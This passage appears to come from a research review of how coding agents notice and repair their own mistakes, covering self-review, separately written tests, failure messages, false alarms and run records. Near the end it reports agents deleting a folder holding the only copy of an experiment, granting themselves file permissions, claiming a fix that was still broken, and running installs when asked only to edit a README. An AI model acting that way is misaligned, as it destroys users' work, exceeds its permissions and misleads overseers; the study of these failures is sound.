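| Instruction to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Recognised that the bug was fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 68.0% | 65.0% |
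| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no changes | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug led it to recognise the situation more often, but it made just as many edits. It stopped editing only when told that making no changes was acceptable. The agent seems to assume that the user expects a change, and more reasoning doesn't remove that assumption. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference well within the margin of error.

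Permission to do nothing can also make an agent leave broken code alone more often. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks where a weaker model had tried and failed to fix the bug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases when it had only the bug report, and in 81.3% when it also had permission to do so. With permission, it left working code unchanged about as often (80.5%), though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the broken cases came from harder tasks. The permission seems to make the agent edit less without making it better at telling which edits the code needs.

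### How often reviews fix code and break it

An unnecessary edit does serious harm only if it breaks something. Three experiments provide the data to estimate both the fix rate α and the damage rate β.

| Reviewer and code | Wrong code fixed (α) | Right code broken (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, contest programs, one edit per round | 2.3% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, contest programs, full rewrite each round | 10.1% | 16.5% |
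| GPT-5.5, its own SWE-bench Verified patches | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| Six models, short programs with planted bugs | about 92% | about 1.7% |

The top two rows come from Wang-Lin and colleagues, who had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same program. The programs were 800 C++ solutions to 20 contest problems, typically about 40 lines long. With single edits, Qwen2.5-7B did even more damage than the other model, breaking correct programs in 42% of rounds and fixing faulty ones in 0.4%.

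In these experiments, the models often cycled between the same versions of a program. One program multiplied a total by the length of a piece of text, which it calculated as `l - k + 1`. In one round, Gemini said that the length should be `l - k + 1`, but replaced that expression with `l - k`. In the next round, it criticized `l - k + 1`, which was no longer in the program, and then put it back. Some cycles alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so the result depended on when someone stopped the process. Cycles were much more common with single edits than with full rewrites, possibly because a model that rewrites everything can keep the parts of the program consistent.

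The damage rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. Both models are small and old, and they had no tests and no memory of earlier rounds. The prompt also left out the contest problem, so the models had to guess what each program was for. Under those conditions, a model can find inconsistencies in the code but can't check whether the code solves the problem.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracks whether the model judges a program to have a bug. Suppressing this pattern stopped all editing, so the model left correct and faulty programs alike unchanged. Like the change of instructions in FixedBench, this altered how readily the model edits without improving its choice of what to edit.

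The GPT-5.5 figures are closer to real development. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), the model reviewed its own patches for 470 tasks without permission to run tests. It fixed 7 of the 90 that had failed and broke 2 of the 380 that had passed, raising its success rate from 80.9% to 81.9%. At these rates, review would stop helping once about 94% of the patches were already right, but nine changed results are too few for a precise estimate. The fix rate may also be too low, since OpenAI judged about 16% of this benchmark's tasks to be seriously flawed, so some of the 90 failures may not have been mistakes.

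GPT-5.5 edited far more correct patches than it broke. Across all 500 tasks, 405 patches passed both before and after the review, and GPT-5.5 edited 86 of them. Other reviews have been more harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol's review of its own changes in Foresight-SWE probably broke at least 17% of the ones that had worked.

The last row is an estimate from Farrag's results. The reviewers rejected about 99% of the buggy programs, and 93% of the fixes they proposed passed the tests. They also rejected 5.9% of the correct programs, and about 29% of the changes they proposed to those programs failed the tests or didn't run. Applying every proposal would therefore break about 1.7% of the correct programs. On the most thorough test suites, only 85% of the fixes for buggy programs passed, so the 92% estimate may be somewhat too high.

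### Attempts to improve judgement

Adding another reviewer doesn't reliably improve code review. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a critic disputes a reviewer's comments on a code change. On 100 real pull requests, the researchers compared the resulting comments with those of human reviewers, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of human comments found. A single reviewer scored 0.495. Adding the critic lowered the score to 0.457 with one set of prompts and raised it to 0.533 with another.

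Training a model to critique code seems to work better than prompting it to. *ExecuCritic* (2026) trains a critic together with the model that writes the code. With the small model Qwen3-8B, this approach solved 3.7 percentage points more of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, than training the coder alone. Setups that only told a model to act as a reviewer did worse than the coder trained alone.

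#### Tests written by a separate agent

Another approach is to give the agent tests that are less likely to share its mistakes. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two agents. The test agent sees the bug report and the original code, but never the attempted fix. It writes a test that must fail on the original code, since a test that passes there can't be detecting the bug. The harness then locks the test, so the repair agent can't change it to make a fix pass. The repair agent writes a fix, and if the test fails, it gets the output and can revise the fix up to five times.

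A bug in Django shows how a separate test helps. A function was supposed to raise an error if a particular argument was anything other than a set. The repair agent's code checked the argument's type only if its value counted as true in Python. An empty list counts as false, so it raised no error. The separate test used an empty list, and the agent changed the condition to check the type unless the argument was missing.

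The benefit depends heavily on the quality of the tests. The next table shows the share of tasks solved. The last column gives the result with one of the benchmark's hidden tests as feedback, which nobody would have in practice.

| Repair agent and benchmark | No separate test | Test written by an agent | Hidden test as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Verified | 81.5% | 85.7% | 89.7% |
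| GPT-5.6, SWE-bench Pro | 61.6% | 62.3% | 73.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, SWE-bench Verified | 61.2% | 57.3% | 69.4% |

Tests that GPT-5.6 wrote for itself brought about half the improvement that a hidden test did on SWE-bench Verified, but almost none of it on SWE-bench Pro. A typical Pro task has three hidden tests of new behaviour instead of one, and each generated test covers only one aspect of the request, so Tao and colleagues suspect that it leaves too much unchecked. Other differences between the benchmarks could also matter.

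The Qwen repair agent did worse with tests written by Qwen than with no tests. Only 22% of those tests failed on the original code and passed on the developers' fix, as a valid test should. A correct fix can fail a bad test, which can lead the agent to break the fix. When GPT-5.6 wrote the tests, the same repair agent solved 65.3% of the tasks.

Tao and colleagues then trained Qwen for each role. The share of valid tests rose to 62%, and the trained pair solved 72.6% of the tasks, 11.4 points more than the original agent. Most of this gain came from first attempts, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 68.3%. The separate tests added the remaining 4.3 points. The system uses more computation than the original agent, and the comparison doesn't correct for this.

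#### Reviewing only when the model is uncertain

Since reviewing correct code risks breaking it, an agent could check its work only where it is most likely to be wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues estimate the model's uncertainty at each step of a run and have it retry the step when uncertainty is high. They tested this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The one-shot success rate rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, but the runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

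The 15.6-point gain is the best result, not the average, but even a smaller gain would make the method worthwhile. The method relies on the model being less certain when it is wrong. This is plausible when the model is choosing between two commands, but less so when it has misread the request, because it may then be confident in every later step. In Mehta's main experiment, GPT-5 failed some tasks on all five runs, with similar patches each time, and its uncertainty may have been low on those tasks.

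## Repair once something outside the agent reports a failure

Agents are poor at judging whether their own work is wrong, but a failing test or a complaint from a user can settle that question for them. If the reports cover every mistake and none of them is false, the chance that a change ends up right after one repair is

p + (1 − p)·r

An agent with p = 0.95 and r = 0.4 would get 97% of its changes right. Over twenty independent requests, repair would raise its chance of getting all of them right from 36% to 54%.

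Researchers have measured repair since 2023, first on short programs and more recently in whole repositories. The results depend heavily on how much information the failure report contains and on what researchers compare repair with.

### Repairing the code or starting again

Repair nearly always looks better than a single attempt, because the model gets another try. To find out whether the error report itself helps, researchers have to compare repair with the same number of fresh attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Code Llama.

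Researchers compare repair with fresh attempts by allowing the same total number of programs for each. The model writes several programs for the same problem, and the researchers run the tests on each. For every program that fails, the model gets the error message, explains what went wrong and writes one or more repaired versions. The researchers work out the chance that at least one program passes, counting both first attempts and repairs, and compare it with pass@k for the same number of fresh attempts. Ten first attempts with one repair each make 20 programs, so the fair comparison is pass@20.

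GPT-4's success rate with this split was 1.05 times its pass@20 on APPS, a collection of programming problems from introductory to competition level. With two first attempts and ten repairs of each, 22 programs in total, it was 0.97 times its pass@22. More first attempts probably helped by making it more likely that one was close to a solution. GPT-4's largest gain over fresh attempts was 8%, and GPT-3.5 gained very little on the same problems.

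Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at working out why a program was wrong, even when they knew it was. To test this, they asked 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. It succeeded 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with its own. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. The repair rate therefore depends partly on a second kind of detection, finding the fault after a test has shown that there is one.

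*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) added the equivalent of a placebo to this comparison. Small models solved 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failure. In one setting, the model got only the original problem again. In another, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. In a third, it saw the failed program and the details of the failed test. The table shows the share of problems solved.

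| Model size (parameters) | Problem only | Failed program and a bare notice | Failed program and test details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt. Its score was 12 points higher after repair with test details, but 18 points higher after fresh attempts. Verma found no measurable benefit from the test details at any model size, and including the failed program made the two smaller models do worse. A likely reason is that they stayed too close to their first approach. When the models were given their failed program, between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

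This penalty was smaller for models with better first attempts and had nearly disappeared at 7 billion parameters. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a leading agent will respond to an error message, but it shows that a comparison with a single attempt can be misleading.

### Gains per round and by type of error

Newer and larger models seem to make better use of error messages. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models released in 2024 and 2025 up to five attempts at each problem. After each failed attempt, the model saw the error message before trying again. All seven models' success rates rose, by 5 to 17 percentage points on the 164 problems of Chen and colleagues' HumanEval and by 16 to 30 points on 257 other short problems.

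As with self-review, the easy mistakes were fixed first, so most of the improvement came early. On HumanEval, 229 first attempts failed across the seven models. The first round of repair fixed 78 of them, or 34%. The second fixed 14% of those that remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. Nearly half of the 229 were still wrong after the fourth round.

Repair rates also depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong answer. An error message about an undefined name identifies almost exactly what to fix, while a wrong answer could come from anywhere in the program's logic. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports the same contrast between crashes and logical errors. It also found that reasoning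 models kept improving from round to round, while the others levelled off early.

Arimbur compared repair with fresh attempts for four of the models. The weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, did better with five fresh attempts, solving 79.9% of the problems compared with 76.8% with repair. Of the three stronger models, two did better with repair and one did equally well with either method. Repair used fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) for all four. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the fresh attempts used random sampling and the repairs did not. Still, it fits Verma's finding that old code hinders a model less when the model's first attempts are good.

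*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* found that GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 couldn't repair their programs for some tasks, whatever the method. After one revision, the programs that would eventually recover already passed a share of the tests 46 percentage points higher than the rest. Showing the models their full history of attempts didn't increase recovery, and on the hardest problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points.

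### What short programs leave out

We can't judge from these experiments how well an agent repairs a repository. Each task is a single function or a short program, so the model can see all the relevant code and rewrite it. In a repository, the fault may be in any of hundreds of files, and the agent has to find it before fixing it. Starting over also takes more work, because somebody has to undo the old change and the agent has to explore the project again.

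In most of these experiments, the model got an error message from the same tests that decided whether its answer was correct. Olausson and colleagues point out that real projects seldom have such tests for each piece of code, and that descriptions of what the code should do are often incomplete. A user who tries a new feature may only be able to say that it doesn't work.

Short programs also can't show the side effects of a repair. If a model rewrites a whole function and it passes every test, there is no other code to break. According to *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), extra rounds of debugging make programs more likely to work mainly because models change more of the code, not because their edits become more precise. In a repository, other features may depend on the code these edits replace.

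### One message after each failure

Cuadron and Gupta tested repair in the request chains of BOBA-Bench. After a submission failed its hidden tests, the agent received a message that verification had failed and that it should fix the code, with no details about what was wrong. It had one round to make the fix before the next request arrived.

In the benchmark's usual setting, each request and the repair round start in a new conversation. The agent gets the message and the description of the latest request, but it can't see how it did the work. The next table shows the results for six of the ten models. The regression columns give the share of chains with a regression at any point, even if the agent fixed it later.

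| Model | Chains completed without messages | Chains completed with messages | Chains with a regression, without messages | Chains with a regression, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 21% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 52% | 64% | 42% | 46% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 69% | 32% | 35% |
| Kimi K3 | 45% | 53% | 44% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 54% | 35% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 | 46% | 47% | 43% | 48% |
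| Average of all ten | 51% | 59% | 35% | 41% |

The gain averaged about nine points but varied widely between models. The share of chains GLM-5.3 completed rose by 22 points with the messages, while the three OpenAI models gained between one and four points, too little to rule out chance. Regressions became more common for every model, although the increase was clear for only four. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this to the missing conversation, without which an agent has to work out again how its code fits together before it can repair it safely.

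The OpenAI models did much better when they could continue the conversation in which they had made the mistake. In a separate experiment with five models, the whole chain ran in one conversation, and the agent again had one chance to repair each failed request. A chain counted as complete only if every request passed, either at first or after the repair. Completion rose from 52% to 68% for GPT-6 Astra and from 44% to 59% for GPT-5.6. The two experiments define completion differently, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them is large enough to suggest that remembering the work helps these models repair it.

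Averaged over the five models, completion in one conversation rose from 48% to 61%, close to what the formula at the start of this section predicts. A completion rate of 48% over twenty independent requests implies a success rate of about 96.4% per request. Repairing 37% of the failures, the average for these models, would raise completion to about 63%.

#### Three ways to count repairs

Cuadron and Gupta report several repair rates for the same message, and they differ because they count different things.

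| Setting | What the rate counts | Repaired after one message |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous conversation, five models | Requests that failed their hidden tests | 29–45% |
| New conversations, ten models | Individual tests that had just started to fail | 28–60% |
| New conversations, two models | Every point in a chain at which a test was still failing | 13% and 17% |

The first row is closest to this report's repair rate r. The second row counts individual tests, and one faulty request can fail several of them. It also includes repairs the agent made while working on the next request, so the proper comparison is with the 8% to 30% of such tests that passed again after the next request when nobody sent a message.

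The third row is low mainly because it counts a failure again at each request until the agent fixes it. A failure that lasts for ten requests appears ten times, whereas one that the agent fixes immediately appears once. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 60% of newly failing tests but succeeded in only 17% of these repair rounds. The message may also have misled the agents, because it referred to the latest request and came with that request's description even when the failing test belonged to a much earlier one.

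### What the message says and how often

Agents repaired many more failures after a single message when it named the failing tests. In one continuous conversation, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its failed requests after the bare message and 46% when the message also listed their names. Kimi K3's rate rose from 29% to 47%. The agents still couldn't read the tests, but a name such as `test_argument_decorator` shows where to look.

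Repeating the bare message helped less and less. GPT-5.6 had repaired 30% of the failures after one message, 44% after three and 54% after eight. If each message had given it an independent 30% chance of success, it would have repaired 94% after eight. GPT-5.6 needed three or four bare messages to repair as many failures as it did after one message with test names. It also made more model calls on failures it never repaired (a median of 78) than on those it did (16.5).

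Repeating the bare message was even less effective when the agents worked in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 17% of cases after one bare message, 29% after four and 45% after a single message with test names. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 13%, 14% and 37%. But repairs prompted by test names broke something else more often, in about 12% of rounds compared with 5% to 7% for the bare message, because the agents changed more code.

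A full description of the problem may help more than a test name. In Foresight-SWE, agents repaired 91.2% of the mostly small defects described to them. In FeatureArc, agents repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed themselves, where they already had some idea of what was wrong.

#### When the message is wrong

A user can also report a problem where there is none. To measure the harm, Cuadron and Gupta ran 100 chains, each in one conversation. The agent received the failure message after every real failure and, at random, after some correct submissions. The table shows the share of chains completed.

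| Messages the agent received | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 49% |
| After real failures only | 60% | 64% |
| Also after 10% of correct submissions | 58% | 64% |
| Also after 30% of correct submissions | 46% | 61% |
| Also after 50% of correct submissions | 47% | 53% |

With only 100 chains, differences of a few points mean little, but frequent false alarms clearly removed most of the benefit. Each false alarm did little damage by itself, as the agents broke the correct code in fewer than 2% of these unnecessary repair rounds.

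But the agents almost never concluded that the message was mistaken. They resubmitted the code unchanged after only about 1% of the false alarms, and otherwise made a change that happened to do no harm. These changes resemble the unnecessary edits in FixedBench. When half of all correct submissions triggered a false alarm, the pointless repairs took up about a third of the model calls.

False alarms did more damage in new conversations, where they led agents to break something in 3.5% to 11.4% of cases, depending on the model and the rate of false alarms. At a 50% false-alarm rate, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 67% of its chains, compared with 69% when it received no messages.

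The higher completion rates depend on a check that catches every failure, which matters if a second agent sends the messages instead of a person. As a reviewer, GPT-6 Astra raised false alarms at a higher rate than any tested here, and Claude Opus 5.5 missed so many wrong implementations that most failures would never trigger a message.

### Repairs that have to keep everything working

A useful repair must fix the reported fault and leave the rest of the software working. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures both with FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks. In each task, a simulated user asks for a feature and then refines it over two to eight stages. In one, the user of a drawing program asks for lines that stay attached to shapes. If a line stays behind when the user drags a shape, the agent receives a report of the problem and can try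 to fix it. The agent gets up to two repair attempts per stage, in the same conversation.

Twelve models completed 51.6% of the tasks when they received only the requests, and 64.1% when they also received failure reports. But only 15.4% of the stages that failed at first became fully correct within two repairs. Feng and colleagues count a stage as correct only if everything requested so far works and the software can still do everything it could before. Even when an agent repaired a requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases.

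How much the reports helped a model had little to do with its score without them. Grok 4.6 went from 37.7% of tasks to 63.9%, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model, only went from 68.9% to 72.1%. Hunyuan's Hy3 gained as little as GPT-6 Astra, even though it started much lower and received about four failure reports per task, compared with two for GPT-6 Astra. *Asuka-Bench* (2026), in which agents also revise their work over several rounds of feedback, similarly describes first attempts and repair as largely separate abilities. A high one-shot score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will respond well to a failure report.

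### Detection and repair of the same failures

Most experiments measure either whether agents notice a failure or whether they can repair one, so the rates for noticing and repairing come from different mistakes. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured both on the same failures. Their agents wrote programs that would later run without them, for example to play an arcade game or compile a daily report from several applications. The agents could test and improve the programs until the programs worked well. In some versions, the agents also had to write checks that would run alongside the program and raise an alarm if an assumption it relied on stopped being true.

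The researchers then changed the environment without telling the agent. They might change what an action does in a game, or the format in which an application returns its data. In most tasks, a program counted as failing if it lost more than half its performance. The table shows how often the checks written by Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, failed to raise an alarm. The last column gives the result of a simple rule that raises an alarm when the program's success count falls below half its usual level.

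| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report) | 28 | 89% | Not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In one of the Seaquest programs, a sensible check missed an obvious failure. The player steers a submarine and rescues divers, and the program checked that the number of divers on board went up by one each time the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check had nothing to test. It reported no failure, even though rescues fell from 3.6 per game to zero.

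To measure repair, Cao and colleagues called the agent back after every failure, whether or not there had been an alarm, and let it run the program in the changed environment without telling it what had changed. Of the failures that had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These totals include programs that had no checks. A repair only had to bring the program back above the failure threshold, but the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81% of their original performance.

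The Seaquest figure depends on which failures count as repairable. The researchers left out one change under which none of the original programs could complete the task. Counting it as 40 unrepaired failures would lower, from 64% to 47%, the share of all Seaquest failures that were both missed and repaired. Three changes also caused 102 of the 107 failures in the Seaquest repair experiment, so the evidence comes mostly from those three.

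#### Why a changed environment is different

These repair rates are much higher than those in BOBA-Bench, but the failures are different. In BOBA-Bench, the agent's code was wrong from the start, and the agent often had to find a fault in its own understanding of the request to repair it. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, the agent had written programs that were right at the time, so it knew what a successful result looked like. When it returned, it could run the program and see how the new environment behaved.

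This may also explain why Codex did equally well here whether the call included a detailed report, a one-bit alert or no information about the failure. Agents in BOBA-Bench, by contrast, did much better when they knew which test had failed.

Detection in the experiment also differs from detection in ordinary coding. The checks had to anticipate unannounced changes, while an agent reviewing a finished feature has the request and the code in front of it. But a game has a score that a program can monitor, and most software changes have nothing comparable. The simple rule in the table works only because somebody has already defined success. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can fail to notice problems it can fix, but its percentages don't apply to ordinary coding mistakes.

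#### Telling the agent what its checks are for

Most of the missed failures in this experiment came from checks that covered too little. In all tasks except AppWorld, the standard instructions asked for checks on what the program relied on, but didn't say that the program would later run alone. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that nobody would be watching and that only an alarm could call the agent back.

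With this paragraph added to the instructions, new Codex programs missed 6% of the failures in Seaquest instead of 69%, and none in AppWorld instead of 95%. The researchers had predicted that the misses would persist. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, and none of the 16 standard programs did. Without these checks, the new programs would have missed 70% of the failures. In AppWorld, where a program can't determine whether its report is correct, Codex compared the answers to different queries for the same information.

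The improvement didn't come just from raising more alarms. The share of normal Seaquest games with a false alarm rose only from 6% to 10%, and normal days in AppWorld had none. Unlike the change of instructions in FixedBench, this one affected what the agent chose to check as well as how readily it acted.

Three open models gained little from the same paragraph in AppWorld, where they still missed 84% to 100% of the failures. So the paragraph isn't a general fix, and it may work only for agents that can work out for themselves which signs of failure to watch for.

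Cao and colleagues also calculated the separate value of detection and repair over ten days of operation, with the environment changing before the fourth day. In the Seaquest runs that failed, the programs delivered 35% of their normal value if nobody called the agent and 46% if the programs' own checks called it. Replacing those checks with a monitor that compared each run with records of normal ones raised this to 81%. Keeping the original checks and replacing the agent with a perfect repairer would have added only one percentage point to the 46%. But the monitor helped little when the agent couldn't repair the program. With two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, it raised the value only from 38% to 46% and 47%, respectively.

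## Records of agent runs in tests and in everyday use

A hidden test shows only whether the finished change works, but the trajectory, which records the steps leading to that change, can show where the run first went wrong, whether the agent revisited the mistake, and what the agent told the user at the end.

*Where Did the Repair First Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 95 runs in which an agent submitted code that worked but was insecure. In 19 of them, the agent had written the vulnerable code itself, and in 14 of those 19, the run had gone wrong before the agent wrote the faulty lines. Across all the cases, the trouble usually began when the agent overlooked a security requirement or chose too weak a defence. A reviewer can find the faulty line in the finished code but needs the record of the run to find the decision that led to it.

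Researchers can trace a mistake through a trajectory only if somebody has found the mistake. Even then, a step that comes before a failure didn't necessarily cause it. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change that step and run the agent again, which most studies of trajectories don't do.

### Run length, checking and success

For all 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents also take more steps on harder tasks, which they fail more often. When the researchers compared runs on the same task, the pattern reversed. On the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, successful runs averaged 44 steps and failed runs 40.

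This second comparison has its own weakness, because the successful and failed runs on a task came from different agents. Stronger models may take more steps without those steps causing their success. Whether or not the extra steps help, the length of a run is a poor predictor of failure.

How agents used their steps was more informative. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent a larger share of their steps on checking (0.50). With only 19 agents, these correlations are rough. An agent can also have a high one-shot success rate without much checking: one built on the model Doubao spent just 0.1% of its steps on checking and still solved 78.5% of the tasks, less than a percentage point behind the best agent.

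Agents also didn't adjust their checking to the task. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined six agents more closely. Whether the fix was small or large, the strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on checks, and the weak ones 12% to 19%. The size of a fix is only a crude measure of difficulty, but the result resembles the one in FeatureArc, where agents spent about the same share of their work on testing after a failed stage as after a successful one. An agent with a good sense of when it was likely to be wrong would probably check more in those cases.

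The same data show how much the model matters compared with the harness. Two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses either both succeeded or both failed on 93% of tasks. Their success rates were 78% and 79%, so their results would have matched on about 67% of tasks if they had been independent. Pairs of agents with the same harness but different models had matching results on 47% to 88% of tasks. Switching between two common harnesses changed the success rate by 19.4 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

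#### Small fixes that every agent missed

All 19 agents failed 12 tasks for which the developers' fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file every time, but in ten cases they made the wrong kind of change, usually because they treated a symptom instead of its cause.

One of these tasks concerns the plotting library Matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution for display. A bug caused it to save the doubled value with the figure, so the resolution doubled again each time someone saved and reopened the figure, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line fix restores the original value before saving. The best agent understood the doubling but spent 61 steps trying to prevent it and edited four files that control the display.

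The agents' fixes for these tasks passed their own tests. Since the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, flawed hidden tests may account for some of the 12 failures.

### Visible errors and silent ones

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) argues that agents succeed by recovering from errors rather than by avoiding them. The company had a language model label about 4,000 errors in 1,805 runs by eight models. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71. The agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% in failed ones. Snorkel has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells training data and test environments, both of which it offers at the end of the post.

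Most of the errors that Snorkel describes produce a message. Mistakes in entering commands were the largest group, at 37%, and agents recovered from 85% of them. They recovered from 96% of errors caused by lacking permission to run a file, typically by granting themselves permission. But they recovered from only 16% of failures to find a server by its name, probably because they could do little about a missing server. The recovery rate therefore depends partly on whether a remedy exists. It also depends on the run's outcome almost by definition, since a run fails if an error ends it.

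Snorkel's figures also suggest that other mistakes went unlabelled. If the averages cover all runs, failed runs had about 0.7 unrecovered errors each, so at least a quarter of them had none. In those runs, the agent recovered from every error that the labelling model found and still failed. A misread request, for example, could go unlabelled because it produces no error message.

#### After the first serious mistake

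In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for mistakes that put the result at risk, whether or not they produced an error message. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs that contained one. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task, so most mistyped commands wouldn't count.

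In 69.5% of runs, the agent never solved the task after its first mistake. In 38.5% of runs, language models that read the records judged that the agent never noticed the mistake. Agents that noticed usually did so after an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

The 69.5% figure is a poor guide to coding because nearly three quarters of the runs came from Terminal-Bench, where agents operate a computer through text commands. Results on software tasks from SWE-bench were very different.

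| | Software tasks | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |
| Next step wrong, after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong, after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |

In the software tasks, agents failed to catch their first mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, yet most of the runs succeeded. Rahman and colleagues attribute these successes to the tools, which exposed mistakes through failing tests or error messages and confirmed repairs through passing tests. In the terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it.

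An agent's tools expose many of its errors while it is working, but they give little help with the ones that remain in the submitted change. This helps explain why agents often succeed at the first attempt yet notice few of their earlier mistakes in a request chain.

The recovery and detection figures are provisional. Rahman and colleagues call them "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study, and the draft still has placeholders for some of the analysis. An agent that fixed its first mistake but failed because of a second one counts as not having recovered. The figures also exclude the roughly 43% of failed runs that had no single turning point.

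#### Finding the mistake from the record

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so a developer usually can't recognise a failure by reading the end of the record. This is expected, because most steps are correct and the last one may only be a submission.

Language models that read the whole record didn't do much better. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them to find the first mistake. On failed software runs, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step 26.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 21.9% of the time but came within three steps in 48.7% of runs.

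The models also had to judge whether a run contained a mistake. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 32% of the failed runs and about 17% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta found the same division between strict and lenient reviewers when models reviewed finished code. Even with the full record of each run, GPT-5.5 was right only about 64% of the time.

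Training seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on the annotators' labels and used it to choose among several runs of each task. The runs it chose solved 90.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 81.8% for single runs by Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified they solved 78.0%, only slightly more than the 76.8% that Gemini 3.5 Flash solved in single runs.

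The records also include cases of harm that no hidden test would catch. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as a success. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, three quarters of which were irreversible.

### How often users correct agents

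Everyday work has no hidden tests, so the best available sign of a mistake is what the user does next. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 user prompts, from open-source developers who agreed to publish their records. It links each session to the code that the developer finally saved to the project.

In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, though Baumann and colleagues note that Anthropic's own 2026 study of agent autonomy found a much higher share. In one session, the agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing the feature was still broken. In another, a user asked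 for a change to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead.

The 46% includes users who changed their minds, since a prompt such as "actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction, so it isn't an error rate. The labels are also unreliable, because the small language model that assigned them agreed with the human labels on 79 of 100 test prompts. Two people who independently labelled 90 of those prompts agreed on 94% of them. If all of the model's mistakes were in the same direction, the true share could be as low as about 25% or as high as 67%.

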